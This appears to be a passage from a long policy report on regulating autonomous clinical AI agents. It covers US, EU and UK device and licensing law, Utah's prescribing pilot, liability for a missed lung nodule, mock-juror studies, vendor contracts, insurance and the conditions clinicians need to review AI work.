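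The same could happen with generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two products, from Cognita and Aidoc, that draft chest X-ray reports. This status speeds up development and review but doesn't permit sale. Both products leave the final report to a radiologist, so clearing them would set no precedent for autonomous reporting. Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance".

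ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act, which was open for comment until 1 December. The bill would divide oversight of AI health products between the FDA and the office that oversees health records technology, let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, and create a way to pay for AI tools.

### Whether software may prescribe

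#### The limits of a state waiver

Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain laws against the companies running its AI pilots, including parts of the medical practice, pharmacy and telehealth acts, according to Holland & Knight. The state has not given the software itself a licence to practise. These waivers can cover diagnosis as well as prescribing. For example, Expect Fitness's software assigns a diagnosis code from a patient's questionnaire and uses it to draft an exercise plan, which a physical therapist checks in the first phase.

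The law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the oncologist Ravi Parikh argue that a state waiver doesn't make autonomous prescribing lawful under federal law. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. A state that waives its rules agrees not to punish a company for acting without a licence, but this doesn't give the company a licence or bind the federal government. The act also treats software intended to treat disease as a device unless an exemption applies.

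The objection about licences matters most once physicians stop approving each renewal. In the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, a licensed physician makes the final decision, so the pharmacy arguably receives an ordinary prescription. In the second phase, the drug could reach a patient before any physician has reviewed the case.

Defenders of state experiments can reply that federal law has always let states decide whom to license. States extended prescribing to nurse practitioners without asking Congress. Defenders can also argue that nobody will learn how an agent handles real renewals without trying it, that a pilot that begins with 250 patients and full review exposes few people to harm, and that other states can wait for the results.

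These are good reasons to run the first phase and collect the data carefully. They don't remove the federal problem, because Utah hasn't licensed anyone or anything here. The state would have a stronger legal position if it kept requiring a physician to approve each prescription until the FDA authorised the software and either the state or Congress settled whether software can be a practitioner.

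#### Bills that would let software prescribe

ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a proposal to settle nationally whether AI may prescribe. House bill 238, sponsored by Representative David Schweikert, would let AI count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025. Its stated purpose is to clarify the law, but an opponent of the Utah pilot could cite it as a sign that existing law doesn't already allow AI to prescribe. Requiring both approvals is a strength because the FDA is equipped to judge the product and a state board is closer to the patients who complain about it.

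A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would make licensing much easier. Under the version the institute posted in September, a state would license the company that runs the AI service, which could then "diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe" without a person supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

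A new company would get a provisional licence for two years, and a full licence once its service performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

The bill therefore reverses the AMA's sequence, because the service could have full authority before anyone had confirmed that it should. Two years might be long enough to confirm this. If human clinicians make a serious error in 1% of cases, reviewers would have to examine roughly 11,000 cases to show that an equally good service errs in fewer than 1.25%. A busy service could supply that many, but somebody independent would have to check them, and patients would bear the risk of a bad service in the meantime.

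The bill has the advantage of naming a company that a state could discipline, and it recognises a provider–patient relationship between that company and the people it treats. But suspending a large AI service could leave many thousands of people without their prescriptions on the same day, far more than suspending one doctor would. A state that licensed such a service would need a plan for moving its patients to clinicians.

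The AMA distinguishes between AI as a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine. NewsBreak's *AMA targets downcoding, AI licensure* reports the AMA's position in November that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The AMA represents doctors, who have an interest in keeping the work. But medical licensing relies on people who have completed years of supervised practice and can lose their livelihood, so any licence for software would need other ways to establish competence and punish negligence.

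Some researchers have proposed licensing frameworks. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper cites one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel and adapts the general idea to device law. Competency tests could inform licensing decisions, but passing them wouldn't make an agent a licensed prescriber.

### Federal programmes that encourage clinical AI

Three programmes in the US health department are already encouraging software that acts more independently. One of them, ADVOCATE, from the research agency ARPA-H, funds AI agents to care for people with heart disease and aims to get FDA authorisation for them. It also funds another agent to supervise them. If the supervisor runs on a similar model to the agents it watches, it may miss the same errors they do.

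ACCESS is a Medicare programme that pays organisations to manage long-term conditions using technology, and it ties payment to patients' results. An organisation therefore earns the same amount for the same result whether a doctor or an agent adjusts Adler's lisinopril, which gives it a reason to prefer the agent. It would lose money over dizzy spells or kidney damage only if the programme also measured those.

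TEMPO, an FDA pilot linked to ACCESS, lets selected companies supply certain digital devices without first meeting some of the usual requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they collect data on patients. It tests in practice, on a limited scale, the trade that the discussion paper only raises as a possibility. Even if the devices do well, the results will provide little evidence about agents with more authority than those in the pilot.

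One department therefore funds the development of these products, pays for their use and decides whether they are safe. *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026) reports that clinical AI has become a top priority for the agency that runs Medicare, and that questions remain about evidence, safety and human oversight. If a programme pays for an agent before the FDA has settled how to test it, the FDA could face pressure to approve it later because patients and clinics would already depend on it.

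### Device law and human oversight in Europe

European Union law regulates products, while each member state decides who may practise medicine. The EU has no exemption like the American one for advice that a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation must assess products in these classes before they are sold.

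The EU's AI Act treats an AI device that needs independent assessment as high-risk, which adds further duties. The maker must design the device so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to staff with suitable training and authority.

These duties don't require a clinician to approve every output. ChestLink could still clear normal chest X-rays alone, as long as somebody could detect a problem and shut the system down. Device law covers whether the product is safe and performs as intended, and the oversight duty adds the question of whether a hospital can control it in use. A radiologist who sees only the X-rays ChestLink passes to her can't oversee the ones it clears, so the hospital would have to give someone access to those and time to look at them.

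The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028. Medical device law still applies, so companies can't sell untested medical software. But a hospital that buys an agent before then may have to write the oversight duties into its own contract to get a stop control and access to the logs.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Its AI Airlock lets selected companies work with the agency on problems that existing rules don't address well, such as how to monitor software after deployment. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. Unlike Utah's programme, the Airlock doesn't suspend any rule about who may treat patients. UK medicines law limits prescribing to listed professions. In September 2025, the MHRA announced a national commission to recommend a new framework for regulating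 AI in health care.

### One follow-up scan under three systems

Suppose Adler's agent reads her chest CT, measures the nodule and orders the next scan with no clinician involved. The agent needs approval as a device in all three systems, because it analyses an image for a medical purpose. Ordering the scan raises another legal problem, because a CT exposes her to radiation.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
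|---|---|---|---|
| Selling software that measures the nodule | Needs FDA authorisation | Needs independent assessment | Must meet UK device rules |
| Ordering the CT without a clinician | Generally barred by state law | Conflicts with the rule that a practitioner is responsible for the scan | Barred, because only a registered health professional may refer |
| Booking a CT that a doctor has ordered | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |

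In the United States, state rules commonly require a licensed practitioner to authorise an X-ray exposure, and CT scans use X-rays. A state could in principle waive its rule, as Utah has done for prescriptions. Medicare would still normally pay only for a scan ordered by the treating doctor or another qualified practitioner, though at 61 Adler is probably too young for Medicare. In the EU, radiation-protection law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure. UK rules also require either a practitioner to decide that the benefit justifies the radiation or staff to apply guidelines the practitioner has issued.

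Most of the difficulty goes away with a small design change: the agent prepares the order and Adler's doctor signs it. The agent then books the scan, reminds Adler and checks that she attended. Signing takes the doctor a few seconds, and waiting a day for the signature does no harm when the scan is due in six months. The legal limit is a far smaller problem for Adler than a similar limit would have been for the patients in the Stanford insulin trial, who needed a new dose every few days.

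The rules are much less clear about ending a patient's follow-up. If the agent marks Adler's follow-up as complete by mistake, it has not ordered a scan or prescribed a drug, so no licensing rule plainly applies. US device law also exempts software for administrative support, and a vendor could describe keeping the list of overdue scans as administration. Yet the mistaken entry could end her follow-up just as a doctor's decision would. Her hospital would have to require a clinician's approval before the agent marks a follow-up as complete, even where the law doesn't.

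## Who answers for harm

An agent can injure a patient even when it operates within the law. Whether anyone must compensate her depends on what she can prove, and public records of earlier harm will rarely be enough proof.

### Reports of harm and their limits

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Most concerned two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood sugar meter. Their makers may report more diligently than others, so these two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. The database also doesn't record how often each device is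 used, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

The reports are also a poor guide to causes. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% didn't specify whether the person reporting was a health professional. The database classes two of the events as deaths, but neither report contained any sign that the device was responsible. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

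Many errors by AI systems are never reported. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease. The software may not have malfunctioned, since one in five patients with a correct 80% estimate should be healthy. Only a comparison across many patients would reveal a fault, but MAUDE collects reports of individual events.

In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters investigated TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its makers added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, which describe at least ten injured patients. That is about nine times as many reports per year, but if surgeons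 also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a link.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming, and the others may have nothing to do with AI.

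Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because the manufacturer has acknowledged a problem and given a cause. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls for 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

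Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw figures. Companies had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The link became much less certain once the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. Recalls also seemed more likely when users hadn't operated a device as its maker expected, and in such cases the maker and the hospital can easily blame each other.

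A recall doesn't show that anybody was hurt, and a company that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than a careless one. Lee and colleagues didn't count software updates that companies hadn't labelled as recalls, so a vendor could fix a dangerous fault in an agent without adding to the study's recall count.

### One missed cancer under three arrangements

Suppose an agent overlooks the nodule on Ruth Adler's CT and reports that her lungs are clear. She has no follow-up scan, and two years later a doctor diagnoses late-stage lung cancer.

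To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and harmed them as a result. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, an article on Romanian practice, lists much the same requirements for a claim against a radiologist: harm, fault and a causal link between them.

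Causation can be hard to prove even when the error is obvious. Suppose prompt treatment would have given Adler a 65% chance of surviving and she now has a 10% chance. She can argue that with prompt treatment she would probably have survived. If her cancer was more aggressive and prompt treatment would have given her only a 45% chance, the delay still lowered her chance by 35 percentage points. But she would probably have died anyway, so under the traditional rule she gets nothing. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance, while English courts generally don't.

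#### A radiologist signed the agent's draft

The obvious defendant is the radiologist, who made the report her own by signing it. Adler would have to show that a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule. Experts could test this by reading Adler's scan, mixed in with others, without knowing what happened to her.

Without such a test, hindsight makes the miss look worse than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that even jurors can see an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out. They then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it, especially if the patient dies.

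Adler could also sue the hospital. If it employs the radiologist, it usually has to pay for her negligence. The hospital may also have been negligent itself, for example by giving her more drafts than anyone could check. Adler would need the workload records to prove this.

The maker would reply that its software only produced a draft and that the radiologist's decision caused the harm. This defence has had some success. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, reports that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

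#### The agent reported alone and a clinician sampled its work

Now suppose the agent issued the report itself, and a radiologist rechecks 5% of its reports each month. She has probably never seen Adler's scan. Adler would have a claim against her only if the scan was in the sample and she missed the nodule, or if she saw a pattern of errors and did nothing.

Adler has a stronger claim against the hospital, since it decided to let the agent report alone. But even if the hospital had neglected the sampling completely, she would struggle to prove that this harmed her, because a proper 5% sample would have had only a 1 in 20 chance of including her scan. A better argument is that earlier samples should have led the hospital to stop the agent before it read her CT.

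That argument depends on how often the agent was wrong. Suppose the radiologist should have checked 50 reports a month for six months, or 300 in total. A careful reviewer would almost certainly have found at least one error if 2% of the reports were wrong, but would have had only a 45% chance if 0.2% were. Adler could therefore lose because the agent was usually accurate, even though her injury is just as serious.

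#### The agent reported alone and nobody reviewed it

If no clinician reviews any of the agent's reports, Adler has to rely mainly on claims against the hospital and the maker. She could argue that no reasonable hospital would have used the agent this way. Evidence that the hospital had never tested the software on its own patients would help her. Her own doctor might also have to explain why he accepted a clear report while her cough persisted.

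An injured patient could sue the maker, claiming that the software was defective. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and where it doesn't, she would have to prove that the maker was careless. Full FDA premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. But Lee and colleagues note that nearly all AI devices enter the market through the less demanding 510(k) route, which usually doesn't protect makers from such claims.

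A single missed nodule doesn't prove a defect. Software with a sensitivity of 90% will miss 1 cancer in 10 even when it works as designed. Adler would need to show that it performed worse than the maker claimed, or that the nodule was so obvious that missing it would be unacceptable even for a competent reader. Rerunning her scan on the same version could show whether the software repeats the mistake. She would need data from many other patients to measure the overall error rate, and the maker and the hospital hold that data.

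| | Main defendant | What Adler must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist signed the draft | Radiologist, or the hospital that employs her | A competent radiologist would have seen the nodule | Competent radiologists also miss nodules |
| Clinician sampled reports later | Hospital | Proper sampling would have stopped the agent in time | The sample would probably not have included her scan |
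| Nobody reviewed the reports | Hospital and maker | Using the agent this way was negligent, or the software was defective | One miss doesn't prove a defect |

### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes some of these difficulties for claims against makers. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, which can now include medically recognised psychological harm.

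The directive also makes it easier for patients to get evidence. According to Cutajar's *Defective By Design* (2026), once a patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. If the maker refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*.

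These changes would help Adler most if the agent reported alone. A disclosure order could give her the miss rates she needs. But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the maker could argue that nobody is entitled to expect software with a published 10% miss rate to find every cancer. Courts will have to decide whether publishing a miss rate protects a maker. It shouldn't protect a maker whose software overlooks large, obvious nodules, because a patient told about a 10% miss rate would assume that the missed cancers were the difficult ones.

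The directive also accounts for software that changes after sale. A maker can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from an update the maker controlled. Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?* notes that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can count as its manufacturer, and that reconfiguring a product may count as a substantial modification. A hospital that rewrote an agent's instructions to let it clear scans by itself might therefore take on a manufacturer's liability.

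Claims against a hospital or radiologist for poor care remain under national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Patients can therefore get help proving that the software was defective, but no equivalent help proving that the hospital supervised it badly.

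Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had adopted a law, while ten others, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. More may have followed since. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline. Delay matters because one private party generally can't sue another under a directive until the state has put it into national law.

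The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. If Adler's hospital had installed its agent in 2025, her claim would usually fall under the old 1985 rules, although Jones Day notes that a substantial later update might bring the agent under the new ones. In October 2026, the United Kingdom's Law Commission proposed treating software similarly, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

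### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

A radiologist's liability for a report she signs may depend on what AI software found. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the US public. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. One group read nothing about AI. The others read that the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the problem or missed it too, and some also read the software's error rates.

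The figures for the brain bleed were:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---:|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of cases cleared by the AI that are diseased. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

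Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by the same group, which varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had disagreed. Nearly 75% of those told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. Among those told that the radiologist had read it both before and after, 53% did. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference is plausibly between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

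Neither experiment shows how real trials would end. The participants read short summaries of hypothetical cases, and most real malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them. The experiments also measured blame rather than safety, since the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage.

Still, a radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to accept the software's positive findings, even when she believes they are wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that this burdens patients with unnecessary follow-up. Fear of a lawsuit could add to automation bias. An earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults also suggested that doctors are legally safer agreeing with AI. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow AI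 advice to give a nonstandard treatment may face less risk of a lawsuit than many assume.

A hospital could reduce the pressure on radiologists to agree with the software by recording why they reject its findings and how often it is wrong at that hospital. If half of its alarms are false, the lawyer for a radiologist who is sued can show that disagreeing with the software is part of her job.

### Contracts and insurance

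A contract between a hospital and a vendor usually can't take away a patient's right to sue, but it can determine which of them ultimately pays. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system LumineticsCore, has said that it accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. This suits a product that makes one narrow diagnosis without a specialist, because the clinic's staff only photograph the eye and have no way to check the result. The company wouldn't necessarily be liable if a clinic used the software on an ineligible patient or failed to act on a referral.

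Other vendors shift the risk to clinicians and hospitals. Their terms may make the clinician solely responsible for every decision, require the hospital to cover the vendor's legal costs, or cap the vendor's liability. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay Adler $1 million, and the contract caps the vendor's share at one year's fees of $50,000. The hospital then bears at least $950,000, even if a faulty update caused the miss. In the EU, a maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient under the directive, although businesses can still divide the cost among themselves.

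According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford University argues that Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves the company's accountability unclear if errors in AI prescribing injure patients. As long as physicians approve every renewal, an injured patient can identify a physician who made the decision. That will no longer be possible once renewals go out before a physician reviews them. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted product with less scrutiny than the product first received. A contract could require the state's consent and a new statement of who is liable before Doctronic adds a new class of drugs.

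Doctronic says it bought malpractice insurance covering its AI. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to collect compensation, but she still has to prove that someone is liable. A hospital's existing policies may not cover an agent. A malpractice policy typically covers the professional services of named clinicians or staff, and an insurer might argue that a report no clinician read isn't such a service. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Before letting an agent act alone, a hospital should have its insurer state in writing whether the policy covers the agent's unreviewed actions.

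### Whether responsibility should follow control

Vaidya reported that some groups representing health-care providers want developers held responsible. Their position is a version of an older argument that whoever can prevent an injury should pay for it. Radiologists are divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's error, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

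The choice matters because, under the decision rule, a hospital that doesn't pay for injuries will drop review too early. Making the radiologist pay doesn't correct this if the hospital sets her workload, because she can't hire a colleague and the hospital has little reason to. Likewise, a maker that could fix a fault has little reason to do so if its contract leaves the hospital to pay for the resulting injuries.

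One reply is that a named clinician gives the patient a clear defendant. Adler knows who signed her report, and that person can lose their licence and usually has insurance. If responsibility instead falls on whoever controlled the part that failed, she may have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the hospital's settings or the review, and each defendant can blame the others. The TruDi lawsuits illustrate this difficulty. Reuters reports that Acclarent, which announced the AI features, says it only distributed the system and did not design or make it.

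This is a good reason to give patients one party they can always sue, but that party doesn't have to be the clinician. If Adler's radiologist read the scan as carefully as a competent colleague would have and still missed the nodule, she wasn't negligent, and Adler gets nothing from her. A better arrangement would let Adler claim against the hospital for any negligent use or supervision of the agent, whoever there was at fault, and let the hospital recover from the maker if the software was defective. Unlike Adler, the hospital chose the agent, knows who supplied it and can negotiate with the vendor before anyone is hurt.

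A small clinic has less bargaining power than a large hospital and may have to accept the vendor's terms. When a product such as LumineticsCore is designed to work without local experts, its maker should therefore answer directly for the diagnosis. Clinicians should remain responsible for what they control, such as whether they heed a warning they had time to read.

### Records, time and the power to refuse

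A clinician who reviews an agent's work can fairly answer for it only if she could review it properly. To show whether she could, the hospital needs to keep the images, the software version, the agent's original output, what the screen showed her, what she changed and how long she had the case open. Audit logs can supply much of this, but only if the hospital keeps them and the vendor can't delete them. The hospital needs to store these records for a long time when disease develops slowly, because under the EU directive a patient whose injury takes years to appear may have up to 25 years to bring a claim, and a court can't order a maker to disclose a record that no longer exists.

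The records can also protect the reviewer. If she recorded her own reading before opening the agent's, an expert can see whether she found the case difficult or copied the draft. If a later update changed how the agent displays small nodules, the stored screen will show what was displayed to her at the time.

A radiologist who checks AI drafts also needs enough time to read each scan carefully. If a careful reading of a chest CT takes ten minutes, she can do 48 in an eight-hour shift without a break. A hospital that gives her 120 drafts in that shift leaves her four minutes for each, and it should answer for the errors that a ten-minute reading would have caught. The hospital should set the workload by timing radiologists as they look for planted errors, because the average time that busy staff take to approve a draft may already be too short.

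Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. A radiologist should be able to reject a draft, read the scan from scratch or ask a colleague for a second opinion without missing a productivity target. A clinician who checks only a sample of the agent's reports needs the power to suspend it the same day and a radiologist available to read the scans it would have cleared. If suspending the agent would leave 200 patients without a report that night, she will probably keep it running.
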